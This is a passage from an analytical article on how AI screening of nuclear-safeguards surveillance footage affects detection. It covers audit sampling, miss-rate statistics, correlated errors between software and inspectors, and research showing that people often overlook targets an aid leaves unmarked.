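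The system has since gone into use. By mid-2025 the IAEA had authorised deep-learning analysis of surveillance images at seven facilities in Canada and validated it for one in Japan. The agency reported that the analysis substantially reduced review time, but gave no error rates.

The agency also plans to build NGMT into NGSR, alongside its own object detection. The two methods could catch some of each other's mistakes, depending on how NGSR combines them. If NGSR flags an event whenever either method does, it will miss fewer events but raise more false alarms. Requiring both to flag it will have the opposite effect. The IAEA describes the methods as complementary but doesn't specify how NGSR will combine them.

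### From 700 events to 11

The Joint Research Centre says NGMT can cut the number of events that need "focused manual review" in six months from 700 to 11, a 98% reduction "while still spotting everything that matters". It did not say which plant this was, how many cameras were used or what method produced the 700 events, although its reference to false alarms suggests scene-change detection. It also did not present the figure as an average across plants.

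A 98% reduction measures only the work saved, and picking 11 of the 700 events at random would save just as much. To show that the tool also found every relevant event, someone would have to review the other 689 and find nothing relevant. Euratom's inspectors may have done this during validation.

Even if all 11 events were relevant and the tool missed none, that would be limited evidence. A tool that misses 23% of relevant events would still have about a 6% chance of finding all 11. To be 95% confident that the miss rate is below 1%, the inspectors would need 299 relevant events without a miss, which would take more than 13 years at 11 every six months. They could pool results from many cameras, but each camera and area has its own model, so a good average could hide a model that performs badly.

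This calculation also assumes that the relevant events are all equally hard to recognise. Real footage contains plenty of ordinary transfers and hardly any diversions, so testing on it mainly measures how well the tool recognises ordinary transfers. That is still useful, because if an operator secretly moved fuel in the usual cask by the usual route, the tool would probably flag the event and the inspector could notice that nobody had declared it. There is much weaker evidence that the tool would flag an unfamiliar container, or a dummy fuel assembly brought in under cover of maintenance.

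Inspectors decide what counts as a relevant event when they label the images. They know the plant, so they are better placed to do this than a software company. But they now have to decide most of this in advance, whereas an inspector who opened all 700 events could judge each one in context. For example, a worker might hang a tarpaulin near the lens the day before a transfer. On reaching the transfer, the inspector could remember the tarpaulin and wonder what it had hidden. A classifier trained on casks would not have learned to flag it, although an inspector who had already clicked through 400 false alarms might miss it too.

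### What "full control" can mean for an unopened event

According to the JRC, inspectors keep "full control over the outcomes of the review". For the 11 flagged events, this means the inspector can look at the images, reject the software's suggestion and ask the operator for an explanation.

For the other 689, the inspectors exercised their control earlier, when they labelled the examples, tested the model and accepted it for use. Casado-Coscolla and colleagues describe this as control over the tasks that the model learns. Inspectors do control the rule for selecting events, but no inspector has judged any of the 689 individually. The person reviewing this year's images may not have trained the model and may not know which examples it learned from.

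Even before AI, inspectors didn't open most surveillance images, because scene-change detection had filtered them out. AI added a second filter. An inspector can explain that the old software ignored images in which less than a certain fraction of the area changed, but it is much harder to explain why a list of several hundred numbers produced a score of 0.02.

The inspector would have more control if the unflagged images stayed available. The JRC's announcement doesn't cover whether they do, or whether anyone samples them. "Focused" manual review might leave room for a quicker look at the rest, and the JRC describes the tool as complementing established practice. At the IAEA, the models mark events inside the program inspectors use to view the images, which suggests inspectors can still open the unflagged ones. If the agency keeps the recordings, an inspector who later finds a broken seal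 can go back to them. But keeping the images available doesn't by itself give inspectors a reason to check them before another problem appears.

A random sample of the unflagged events would provide that reason. In the JRC's example, opening one in ten of them would add about 69 events every six months, and the inspector would still have nearly 90% less to review than before. The sample would catch some of the events the AI missed, depending on its size, and would provide evidence about the miss rate at that camera. The inspectorates already use random sampling in their checks on nuclear material. The IAEA's 2026 list of capabilities it wants to develop includes tools for planning random inspections and for sampling items at random, but not for sampling the images that AI leaves out.

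Other equipment can also help reveal a diversion when the software misses an image. A radiation monitor may record a cask that the image software ignored, and a seal may show that someone opened a container. In the year to mid-2025, the IAEA authorised a program for reviewing data from such equipment, developed with the European Commission, at more than 20 additional facilities. The protection in these cases would come from the second instrument, not from the inspector's control over the image review.

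### Searching the images with words

Multimodal models, which process text and images together, may be the next step. Many of them convert both into lists of numbers, with similar lists for a description and a matching picture. An inspector could type "a drum on a forklift" and get the closest images without first labelling any drums.

*FatCat* (Puyleart, Grimes and colleagues, 2026) describes review tools that Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States developed with such models and tried at a training exercise that produced images similar to those in safeguards. The software processed the images overnight, and the participants saw the results on the last day. They liked being able to use text prompts. The trial showed that the tools could work quickly on new images, but the participants' approval does not show how often the tools missed something.

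Experts at the IAEA's 2025 workshop suggested exploring multimodal models to detect unexpected movements, which no predefined list of activities can fully cover. In 2021, the agency's developers were already experimenting with a network that learned from unlabelled footage and flagged unexpected behaviour, with promising early results. The sensitivity of the images need not rule out large models, because these can run on the agency's own computers. Its safeguards department already uses an offline chatbot for administrative work.

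Text search could let inspectors find images that a cask-detection model did not flag, if the software indexed the whole recording. Inspectors would still have to know what to search for, since a search for drums may not find a toolbox. A search that ranks images by similarity also returns the closest matches even if none are relevant, so it can produce its own false alarms. Inspectors could search for "anything unusual" instead, but they would then rely on the model to determine what is usual in that plant.

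## How much can human review add to the chance of detection?

Human review finds events that the software missed only if someone also looks at unflagged data. The gain depends on how much of that data people check and how well they recognise events in it.

### Screening compared with an unaided inspector

Let s be the share of relevant events that the model flags, and h the chance that an inspector confirms a relevant event once the model has flagged it. The inspector also audits a random share a of the unflagged events, and recognises a relevant event there with probability u. The detection probability is then

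P = s·h + (1 − s)·a·u

The first part of the formula covers events that the model flags and the inspector confirms. The second covers events that the model misses but the inspector recognises in the audit. Each part multiplies the chance that an event is selected for review by the chance that the inspector recognises it. The IAEA uses the same approach when it samples nuclear material. The formula leaves out anything the camera did not record.

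Suppose, for illustration, that h = 0.98, a = 0.05 and u = 0.8, and that an unaided inspector who opens every event detects 80% of the relevant ones. The 80% is a reasonable guess. *The Role of Visual Inspection in the 21st Century*, by See, Drury and colleagues, reports that people typically make errors in 20% to 30% of cases in all but the simplest inspection tasks, and that in manufacturing they miss defects much more often than they raise false alarms. It is uncertain how well those rates apply to surveillance images.

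Screening matches the unaided inspector when

0.98s + 0.04(1 − s) = 0.80, which gives s = 0.76 / 0.94 ≈ 0.81

A model that flags 81% of relevant events would therefore match the unaided inspector's detection rate with much less work. A model that flags 95% would raise detection to about 93%, and one that flags 70% would lower it to about 70%. Screening can therefore improve on people working alone. Any assessment of the software's mistakes has to compare them with those a person makes by the six-hundredth event of the week.

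The result depends heavily on h. It is plausibly higher than the unaided inspector's 80%, because a flag shows the inspector where to look, and See and colleagues describe search as the part of inspection that people are least likely to do well. But they also warn that automation can turn an active inspector into a passive supervisor whose attention drifts. If h fell to 0.80, the model would have to flag every relevant event just to match the unaided inspector.

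A 5% audit adds very little to the chance of detection. If the model flags 90% of relevant events, the audit raises detection from 88.2% to 88.6%. Opening every unflagged event would raise it to 96.2%, but would use up all the time the software had saved.

*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of checks on food assistance payments in the United States, has a similar structure. AI flags some cases, reviewers try to correct the flagged errors, and in one version ordinary review also covers the unflagged cases. When the simulated reviewers corrected only 60% of the real errors flagged, instead of 80%, 17 jurisdictions reached the target with AI-only review and 24 with the combined version. When the AI flagged a smaller share of errors, the numbers were 17 and 25. Most of the difference came from reviewing unflagged cases. Poor correction of flagged errors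 hurt the combined version slightly more than missed flags did, because flagged cases received no ordinary review afterwards. An inspectorate that audits only unflagged events would have the same gap, since nobody would recheck a real event that an inspector had wrongly dismissed.

Real data also show that an early filter can lose items that a later stage would have found. *Evaluating AI-based Scientific Knowledge Synthesis with Epidemiological Systematic Reviews* (2026) compared a language model's selection of papers with that of human reviewers. When the model screened abstracts and then read the surviving papers in full, it found 81% of the papers that the humans had included. When it skipped the abstract stage and read everything, it found 89%, but the run took 2.3 times as long and the cost of converting the papers to text rose from about $37 to $303. When humans screened the abstracts,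 it found 92%, though this figure may overstate the benefit of human screening because human decisions were also the standard of correctness. The gap between 81% and 89% is stronger evidence of the filter's effect, because the same model did all the reading and lost the additional papers when it screened abstracts.

### How many unflagged events would an inspector have to open?

In the Joint Research Centre's example, the software left 689 of 700 events unflagged. The IAEA's sampling formula, n = N × (1 − β^(1/D)), can also give the number of those events to audit, n. Here N is 689, D is the number of relevant events the software missed, and β is still the accepted chance of finding none of them. The table gives approximate results for the agency's three standard levels, assuming the inspector recognises every relevant event on opening it.

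| Relevant events missed | 20% chance of finding at least one | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 138 | 345 | 620 |
| 3 | 49 | 142 | 369 |
| 10 | 15 | 46 | 142 |

To have a 90% chance of finding a single missed event, the inspector would have to open about 90% of the footage that the software had set aside. Including the 11 flagged events, the inspector would review 631 of the original 700, which reduces the saving from 98% to about 10%. Even a 50% chance would cut the saving by about half. A more exact formula wouldn't help, because Krieger and Burr's *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* shows that the exact calculation reduces the IAEA's approximate sample size by at most three in cases relevant to safeguards.

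The same formula gives much smaller samples when inspectors check nuclear material. Geist (2017), in *IAEA Sampling Plan*, a training guide from Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, works through a power plant with 100 fuel assemblies of low enriched uranium. Each holds 5.2 kg of uranium-235, so a diverter would have to replace 15 of them with dummies to obtain one significant quantity. An inspector who checks five assemblies at random has a 50% chance of picking at least one dummy, which is enough to detect the diversion. The small sample works because the diverter has to falsify many items. Surveillance lacks this advantage, because a single cask can carry enough spent fuel for a significant quantity of plutonium, and its departure may produce only one event. Geist gives 90% as the required detection probability for plutonium, which is the column of the table with the largest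 samples.

People don't recognise everything they open, so the real audit would have to be larger still. *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation* (2026), which considers how to inspect satellites for nuclear warheads, includes an approximation for this case. In the notation used here, the chance of finding at least one missed event is

1 − (1 − u·n/N)^D

If u is 0.8, it takes 431 checks to have a 50% chance of finding a single missed event. A 90% chance is impossible, because checking all 689 would give only 80%. If there are three missed events, a 90% chance of finding at least one takes about 462 checks.

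A small audit is better suited to judging the model. If the software missed ten relevant events in six months, opening 142 of the unflagged events would probably expose the problem, and the inspector would still have 78% less to review than before. But if the model missed only one event every six months, the problem could go undetected for a long time. An inspector who opened one unflagged event in ten, with u at 0.8, would have an 8% chance of finding the miss in any half-year. The chance of having found at least one miss would still be slightly under 50% after four years, which is far longer than the IAEA's three-month goal for spent fuel.

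### What a record without misses proves

Suppose a model has flagged every one of n relevant events in a test. If its true miss rate is m, and the events are independent of each other, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − m)^n. The 95% upper limit is the miss rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. *Missing data as data* credits this "rule of three" to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug companies use it for side effects that nobody observed in a trial. If 300 patients took a drug and none had a seizure, the true rate could still be as high as 1%.

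A screening model that catches all of 30 relevant events could still have a miss rate of up to 10%. If it catches all of 100, the rate could be up to 3%. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends this rule of three only for samples above 30, because the approximation is rough for smaller ones. With 11 events, it gives a limit of 27%, while the exact limit is 24%. If the model misses one event in 300, its miss rate could be up to about 1.6%, compared with 1% if it misses none.

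Pooling results from cameras with separate models doesn't solve this problem. If ten models each have a record of 30 events with no misses, the pooled record of 300 suggests an average miss rate of no more than 1%. But nine perfect models and one that misses a tenth of relevant events would also average 1%. The inspector responsible for the tenth camera needs the limit for that camera, which is 10%.

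The rule also requires someone to identify the n relevant events without relying on the model. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* makes the same point about drugs, where a count of zero adverse effects means little if nobody looked carefully. Inspectors who have opened only flagged events know how many flags were false, but they have no record of what the model missed, so n is zero for the purposes of the rule.

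Comparing several reviewers helps, but it can't give a complete count of what they missed. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) compares nine sets of decisions, by people and by language models, about which papers belonged in a literature review. Of the 316 papers that proved eligible, only 84 appeared in all nine sets. Seven appeared in just one set, always a human one. The researchers could confirm a paper's eligibility only if at least one of the four original workflows had passed it on, so any eligible papers that all four rejected weren't counted.

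In reactor inspection, the n test cases come from blocks with known flaws. If an ultrasonic system finds all 30 hidden cracks in a set of blocks, its miss rate for cracks of that kind is probably below 10%. To get test cases for safeguards, inspectors can review a full stretch of footage before they see the model's output, or stage events themselves.

### When the software and the inspector miss the same events

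If the software misses 10% of relevant events and so does an inspector who looks at the same images, both will miss only 1% if their misses are independent, which means that an event the software missed is no harder than average for the inspector. Usually it will be harder, because poor light, a cask half hidden behind a crane, or a crack echo buried in the noise of a coarse-grained weld can make both miss an event.

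If m₁ and m₂ are the two miss rates and ρ is the correlation between misses, the share of events that both miss is

m₁·m₂ + ρ·√(m₁(1 − m₁)·m₂(1 − m₂))

If each check misses 10% of cases and their misses have a correlation of 0.5, the chance that both miss a case is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09, or 5.5%. The second check then catches 45% of what the first misses, compared with 90% if the two were independent.

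Nuclear safety analysts have long allowed for this problem when estimating human error. They use a method called THERP, published in 1983, to assign one of five levels of dependence to two successive human actions. At "high dependence", someone who has failed the first action fails the second with probability (1 + k)/2, where k is the person's ordinary error rate for the second action. If both error rates are 10%, the chance of failing both is again 5.5%, compared with about 2.3% at "moderate dependence" and about 1.5% at "low dependence".

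These levels look more precise than they are. Yang and Park (2026) point out in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* that the method's creators documented no basis for the values and advised later researchers to revise them, yet analysts have used them unchanged for over four decades. Yang and Park estimated dependence from the errors of students who operated a simulated reactor, on a scale where 0% means independence and 100% means that the second failure always follows the first. Their values for eight pairs of actions ranged from about 20% to 100%.

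That range probably overstates the dependence. Each of the eight pairs had only one or two joint failures in 12 to 16 trials. Yang and Park also assumed an ordinary error rate of 0.1%, although the students failed the first action of a pair in 6% to 33% of trials. With an assumed rate that low, almost any joint failure looks like dependence. They call the analysis preliminary, and it concerns successive actions by one person, so it doesn't supply a value of ρ for software and an inspector. It does show how little evidence supports the standard numbers, even in an industry that has long considered the problem.

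Research on face recognition shows more directly that a reviewer's performance depends on the software. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026), untrained people judged pairs of faces that commercial algorithms had wrongly matched. At the strictest security setting, they caught about 80% of the false matches. But the rate at which they accepted false matches varied nearly twofold among four algorithms, even when the algorithms were about equally accurate. Accepting a false match is a commission error rather than a miss, so these numbers don't transfer to surveillance. Still, h in the formula belongs to a particular combination of people and software, so an inspectorate that replaces its model with an equally accurate one should measure h again.

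Correlated misses also make the audit less effective, because u is the chance that the inspector recognises an event the software missed. If a model detects 90% of relevant events and an inspector would detect 80% unaided, u is 0.8 when their misses are independent. With a correlation of 0.5, both miss the same 8% of all relevant events, which is four-fifths of the model's misses, so u is only 0.2. Opening every unflagged event would then raise detection from 88.2% to 90.2%, compared with 96.2% if the misses were independent.

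Two reviewers who compare results may not notice that they tend to miss the same events. A common way to estimate an unknown total is to multiply the two reviewers' counts and divide by the number of events both found. Suppose there are 200 relevant events and each reviewer finds 180. If their misses are independent, both will find about 162 of the same events, and the estimate is 180 × 180 / 162, or 200, the correct total. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, they will have 171 events in common and 189 in total, and the estimate falls to 189.5. The reviewers would conclude that they had found nearly every event, when they had missed 11.

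### When someone chooses the event to avoid detection

Every detection rate given so far is an average over some mix of events. In reactor safety, such an average can be a fair guide if the test flaws resemble real ones, because nobody picks the size and position of a crack to evade the inspector. In safeguards, it may be a poor guide to the chance of catching a state that is trying to evade detection. Suppose 99% of the relevant movements at a plant involve the usual cask, which the whole process detects 95% of the time, and 1% involve an unusual container, which it detects 10% of the time. The average detection rate is 94%, but a state that knows about the unusual container's lower rate will use that container and face a 10% chance of detection.

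The operator sees neither the model's scores nor the inspector's threshold. This secrecy helps, because a diverter who guesses wrong may get caught. But the operator knows what ordinary work at the plant looks like, and therefore roughly what the training images contain. It can also experiment at no risk by moving an odd but harmless container past the camera. If the inspectors never ask about the container, they may not have seen it.

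An inspected party may be able to make an alarm less sensitive. *Cerium ruthenium low-energy antineutrino measurements for safeguarding military naval reactors* (2021) analyses a proposed detector whose false alarm rate must stay below 5%. The inspected country could choose an arrangement that forced inspectors to set the alarm threshold as high as possible, reducing their chance of detecting a diversion. The paper therefore requires a detection probability that holds whatever the country does. An operator under camera surveillance could try something similar by scheduling a lot of innocent crane work near the fuel pond, until inspectors grew tired of the false alarms and made the software less sensitive.

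By the same reasoning, a screening model's worst detection rate for any feasible method of diversion matters more than its average. Nobody can test every method, so the IAEA has to rely on other measures that a diverter must defeat as well. If the measures fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − P₁)(1 − P₂)(1 − P₃)

Suppose, again only for illustration, that image review has a 10% chance of exposing the unusual container, a seal on the fuel store 50%, and a later measurement of the fuel 50%. The combined chance is 77.5%. Doubling the chance for image review to 20% would raise the combined chance only to 80%. The IAEA normally applies two containment or surveillance measures, such as a seal and a camera, where the material is difficult to verify again. The two work on different principles, so bad light won't affect the seal. A diverter could still make both fail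 together, for instance with one false maintenance story that explains both a broken seal and an odd movement.

Accounting gives inspectors more time to detect a diversion than cameras do. A cask crosses the camera's view in minutes, but inspectors can discover missing fuel at any later measurement unless the diverter has replaced it with a convincing substitute or borrowed other fuel to cover the gap. If the diverter leaves the records alone, an inspector who measures the right container can find the difference between the declared and actual amounts. If the diverter adjusts the records, the loss appears as material unaccounted for. In a large bulk-handling plant, however, a diverter might hide a small loss within the ordinary measurement error, and the IAEA acknowledges that the chance of detection is then low.

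Unannounced and random inspections make it harder for a diverter to plan. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) extends a classic model in which an inspector has a limited number of visits to spread over a longer series of periods, and the other side can count them. If there is one visit per year and a violation leaves no trace, a patient violator can wait for the visit and act afterwards, even if the month is chosen at random. If the inspector instead makes a fresh random draw each month, with a one-in-twelve chance of a visit, the violator faces the same risk every month, whatever has happened before. Audits of unflagged footage should also be scheduled this way, so that an operator can never work out that the current period's audit is over.

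The IAEA's standard agreement allows it to carry out some routine inspections without notice, on the principle of random sampling. At fuel fabrication plants, the operator sends its operating data to an electronic "mailbox" almost in real time, and inspectors arrive at short notice on random dates. The operator therefore has to commit to this data before it knows whether anyone will come to check it. Inspectors can also visit two plants at the same time to stop them from showing the same borrowed material at both.

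These measures can also deter a diversion that they wouldn't reliably detect. If a state would gain G from an undetected diversion and lose L if the agency caught it, diversion isn't worthwhile once the probability of detection exceeds G/(G + L). When the loss is four times the gain, any chance above 20% is enough. But inspectors can't measure either quantity, and a government that considers a bomb essential to its survival may accept a very high chance of being caught. Against such a government, detection is useful mainly because it gives other states time to respond.

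## Do people notice when the software is wrong?

People catch some of the software's mistakes, but they are much better at rejecting a false alarm than at noticing a miss. In experiments that Sandia National Laboratories designed with safeguards in mind, viewers often overlooked more than half of the targets the software had left unmarked, even though they could see every image. Viewers without software overlooked only about a quarter of the targets. A miss is the more serious error in safeguards, so inspectorates can't assume that human review will catch it.

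### Why people check less

People miss software errors partly because they are busy with other tasks. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the experimental research and found that complacency appears when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. Experts were prone to this as well as beginners, and practice alone didn't prevent it. An inspector who has a report to write, an operator to answer and a week of footage to review will tend to neglect the job that the software already seems to be doing.

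Checking also takes effort, and with reliable software it rarely finds an error. Suppose each check takes three minutes and catches any error. On average, an inspector will find one error per hour of checking if the software is wrong once in 20 outputs, but only one every 50 hours if it is wrong once in 1,000. After a few weeks of finding nothing, most people will check less carefully, usually without missing an error.

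Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that it is often unfair to call this complacency. Someone who divides their attention sensibly will check a reliable instrument less often than an unreliable one, and so will sometimes miss a fault in the reliable one. In their view, people are complacent only if they check less than the best strategy requires. This standard is fair to reviewers, but the best strategy depends on whose losses count. Checking is tedious for the reviewer, while a missed diversion harms other countries, so an inspectorate should want more checking than its reviewers would choose.

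In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured how much a computer aid can reduce vigilance. Students performed a simulated flight task using gauges, and some also had a computer that monitored the gauges and recommended actions. When the computer failed to announce an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it on the same events. The events were therefore easy to spot, and most of the omission errors came from having the aid. The aided students also made commission errors, following recommendations that contradicted both their training and fully reliable gauges.

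The same three researchers then tested whether accountability reduces automation bias. In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), people showed less of this bias when they had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Making inspectors answer for their findings may therefore help them catch some errors, as well as establish who is to blame. But this result concerns accountability for getting things right, so it is not evidence that holding inspectors to a quota of cleared images would have the same benefit.

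In *Automation bias and errors* (2000), Skitka and colleagues compared two-person crews with people working alone. The crews were just as likely to miss events that the computer didn't announce and to follow its wrong recommendations. Two inspectors reviewing the same AI output may therefore do little better than one. Training about automation bias made people less likely to follow wrong recommendations, but no less likely to miss unannounced events.

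### Why rare targets are easier to miss

People miss some things just because they are rare. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed this in 2005 by varying the share of images that contained a target. When the share fell from 50% to 1%, the proportion of targets people missed rose from 7% to 30%, as *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) recounts.

People who rarely find a target are more likely to miss one, partly because they give up each search sooner, want stronger evidence before they call an unclear shape a target, and let their minds drift. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) attributes most misses of rare targets to wandering attention, based on a study in which 60 people searched for targets that appeared either 10% or 50% of the time.

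Professionals are susceptible too. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) calls the effect stubborn and cites studies that found it in trained radiologists and airport screeners. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (2017) reports that Wolfe's group tried seven remedies. Forcing people to respond more slowly didn't help, and neither did having two people search together. Only short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, raised detection, but they also raised false alarms.

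AI screening makes targets even rarer for anyone checking the unflagged images. According to the Joint Research Centre, less than 0.01% of surveillance images are relevant. If software flags 95% of the relevant images, fewer than about one in 200,000 of the unflagged images is relevant. Wolfe's rarest targets were 2,000 times as common as that.

### Searching for a T with an unreliable aid

Sandia's main experiments used a standard laboratory search task. Each image shows ten grey letters on a cloudy grey background, and the viewer has to decide whether they include a T with its crossbar exactly in the middle. The other letters, which the researchers call Ls, have an off-centre crossbar. The task requires no nuclear knowledge, but the researchers chose it because it relies on the same basic mental processes as searching a satellite photograph or a storage hall.

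*Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* (Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues, 2024) reports five experiments, with 1,435 people in the final analysis. Participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay, and each earned $2. Each person judged 120 images, most of which contained the letter T.

In four of the experiments, a blue box marked the letter that a machine-learning model had supposedly identified as a T. The researchers, not a model, placed the boxes so that they could control how often the aid was wrong and in what way. They warned people that it wouldn't always be right. Sometimes they boxed an L in an image without a T (a false alarm), and sometimes they left a T unmarked (a miss). They also combined the two errors by boxing an L when there was an unmarked T elsewhere in the image.

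Without boxes, people judged 80% of the images correctly and found 74% of the Ts. *Cognitive Impacts of Computer Vision-Based Decision Support* (Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues, 2022), an earlier account of the research, reported unaided accuracy of 79% and concluded that even an aid that was right only half the time helped. In the 2024 figures, people with that aid judged 87% of the images correctly, and people whose aid was right 95% of the time reached 97%. Even the worst aid boxed 32 of the 72 Ts, so people did not have to search those images.

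The comparison with unaided viewers isn't quite fair, though. So many people clicked at random in the unaided experiment that the researchers required "master" workers for the next one, people to whom Amazon had given a special qualification for consistently good work. The analysis left out the random clickers, but the master workers were probably still better at the task, which could explain some of the rise from 80% to 87%. In the later experiments, which did not require the qualification, people whose aid was right 70% of the time were 80% to 91% accurate overall, depending on the instructions and the mix of errors. The researchers did not test the least accurate aids on these workers.

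The images on which the aid was wrong are more informative. The table shows how two groups did on the same sets of images. The first group were master workers. The second did not need the master qualification and got an extra reminder to do their best on every image.

| Aid's accuracy | False boxes rejected by master workers | Unmarked Ts found by master workers | False boxes rejected by other workers | Unmarked Ts found by other workers |
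|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 94% | 66% | 41% | 28% |
| 80% | 97% | 67% | 33% | 20% |
| 90% | 89% | 52% | 55% | 30% |

Both groups found fewer of the unmarked Ts than the 74% that people found without an aid. For the master workers, this comparison probably understates the harm, because they were likely better searchers than the people who searched without an aid. In the last three experiments, people found on average between 19% and 51% of the unmarked Ts, depending on the condition.

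The evidence that people catch fewer errors as the aid improves is weaker. Among the master workers, those whose aid was right 95% of the time rejected significantly fewer false boxes than those whose aid was right half the time. In 2022 the team reported that a second experiment confirmed this. The fuller 2024 analysis found only a downward trend that could have been chance in that experiment, and no consistent decline in the later ones. A very accurate aid also makes few errors to test people on. At 95% accuracy, each person saw only two false alarms and two plain misses.

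A more accurate aid can leave fewer errors overall even if people check it less. When the aid's accuracy rose from 70% to 90%, the number of Ts in images without any box fell from 12 to four. The master workers overlooked about four of those Ts at 70% accuracy and about two at 90%. If they had kept searching as well as they did at 70%, they would have overlooked about 1.4 at 90%, so their reduced vigilance cancelled only part of the gain.

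That is less reassuring in safeguards, where a state may deliberately do what the software tends to miss. Its chance of being caught then depends on how often inspectors are right when the software is wrong. The master workers with the 90% aid were right 52% of the time when the aid was wrong, although their overall accuracy was 96%.

### Why a wrong box is easier to reject than a missing box is to notice

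A box shows the viewer where to look, so to reject a wrong one, the viewer only has to check whether a single letter is a T. When the software fails to mark a T, the image looks at first like one with no T in it. The viewer has to search all ten letters to discover the mistake, and may still not see the T.

Response times suggest that people made the two mistakes for different reasons. In the experiment where some groups saw only false alarms, people who wrongly accepted a box answered faster than people who rejected it, so they probably hadn't looked closely. Most people rejected nearly all the false boxes, but a minority accepted nearly all of them: five people with the 70% aid and 11 with the 90% aid, in groups of roughly 30. An inspectorate's reviewers could therefore perform respectably on average even if a few of them approved almost everything.

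When the aid's only errors were misses, people who failed to find the T took about as long as people who found it. Many of those who failed had evidently searched for it. Telling such reviewers to pay attention may not help much, because they were already trying.

This also limits what an audit of unflagged surveillance events can achieve. The estimate that opening all of them would raise detection from 88.2% to 96.2% assumed that the inspector recognises 80% of the events the model missed. In Sandia's experiment, people using a 90% aid whose only errors were misses found 37% of the targets it left unmarked. At that rate, detection would reach only 91.9%.

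The mix of errors may also matter. Among people using the 90% aid, those whose aid made twice as many false alarms as misses rejected 89% of the false boxes and found 44% of the unmarked Ts. When the proportions were reversed, the figures were 50% and 26%. The difference in unmarked Ts could be due to chance, but the researchers think a few obvious mistakes keep people alert to the others.

For this reason, and because misses are harder to correct, the 2022 paper recommends setting safeguards software to accept more false alarms in exchange for fewer misses. The IAEA's safeguards department seems to have the same priority. *Evaluating The Cognitive Impacts Of Errors From Analytical Tools* (Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues, 2020) reports that the department has said it has "zero tolerance" for false negatives in some machine-learning tools, a standard no model can be guaranteed to meet. Reviewers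 will also put up with only so many false alarms, and because real events are rare in surveillance, they will reach that limit much sooner than in an experiment where most images contain a target.

The 2022 paper also suggests that developers should settle for reasonable accuracy and deploy their tools sooner, since even a mediocre aid helps. This is sensible for a tool that marks objects in images the inspector will look at anyway, but not for AI screening, where a poor model can hide things from the inspector. Sandia's participants saw all 120 images, so a poor aid could distract them but couldn't hide anything.

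### Do warnings help?

Matzen and colleagues also varied the instructions. They warned one group that the model might miss a T, said this was the most concerning type of error, and told participants to look out for it. That group found about 30% of the unmarked Ts at each level of accuracy, not significantly more than the groups that received other warnings. This casts doubt on rules that rely on awareness of automation bias, as Article 14 of the EU's AI Act does.

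A broader warning to look out for all model errors worked better. People who received it found 35% to 41% of the unmarked Ts, compared with 20% to 30% for people told only to do their best. They also rejected more of the false boxes.

The most effective instruction for finding unmarked Ts told people that correctly identifying every image without a T was the most important part of the task, whether or not the model was right. It didn't mention the model's mistakes. People then spent more time on images that had no box, and found 51%, 36% and 38% of the unmarked Ts with the 70%, 80% and 90% aids. All three results were well below the 74% that unaided viewers found. The instruction probably helped because it gave people a concrete job, which was to confirm that the apparently empty images really were empty. The exact wording isn't safe to rely on, because the researchers had thought people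 might take it the opposite way and concentrate on the boxes.

*Evaluating the Impact of Algorithm Confidence Ratings on Human Decision Making*, by Jones, Trumbo and colleagues, describes another Sandia search experiment, which compared accurate ratings of the model's confidence with random ratings, ratings that were too high or too low, and no ratings. Random ratings probably harmed performance. Non-random ratings seemed to help people stay accurate over time, but accurate ratings helped no more than biased ones. People apparently used the ratings as a rough guide, so an inspector probably wouldn't get much more from a carefully calibrated score of 0.87 than from a rough one.

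### Experts and novices looking for cooling towers

A T is easy to recognise once the viewer looks at it, unlike most things inspectors search for. Sandia therefore repeated the test with photographs of real structures. The targets were hyperboloid cooling towers, the tall, narrow-waisted concrete towers beside many power stations. The other photographs showed smokestacks, windmills and plumes of steam whose source was out of sight. Some participants had no aid, and others had one that was right 80% of the time.

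False alarms became a serious problem with this task. In the letter task they had reduced performance only when the aid was very accurate, but *Not All Errors Are Created Equal* (Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues, 2021) found that a box around the wrong kind of tower misled people even when the aid was 80% accurate. *User Performance Differences in Domain-General and Domain-Specific Interactions with ML* (Gastelum, Divis and colleagues, 2021) reports that on photographs without a cooling tower, the online participants were less accurate with the aid than without it. Many of them probably didn't know what a hyperboloid tower looked like and deferred to the box. This is a commission error, but it comes from ignorance more than laziness, and looking harder wouldn't have prevented it.

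To test that explanation, the team gave the same photographs to a small number of nuclear fuel cycle experts at Sandia. Correct boxes helped both groups, especially the novices. With wrong or missing boxes, the novices were less accurate than with no aid, while the experts were about as accurate. The experts were still better at rejecting false boxes than at finding unmarked towers. The team's final report, *Assessing Cognitive Impacts of Errors from Machine Learning and Deep Learning Models*, adds that novices relied on the aid more than experts did for the most difficult photographs, where a real model would be most likely to fail.

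The result for experts is encouraging, but the group was small, so a moderate loss of accuracy could easily have been missed. *The Cognitive Effects of Machine Learning Aid in Domain-Specific and Domain-General Tasks* (Divis, Howell and colleagues, 2022) also points out that inspectors sometimes have to assess unfamiliar technology, and may then behave more like novices. An inspector who has spent years at fuel ponds could recognise a transfer cask at a glance and still defer to the software about a piece of enrichment equipment. The paper concludes from the differences between the two tasks that developers need to test an aid's effect in the setting where people will use it.

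### Voice assistants that examine seals

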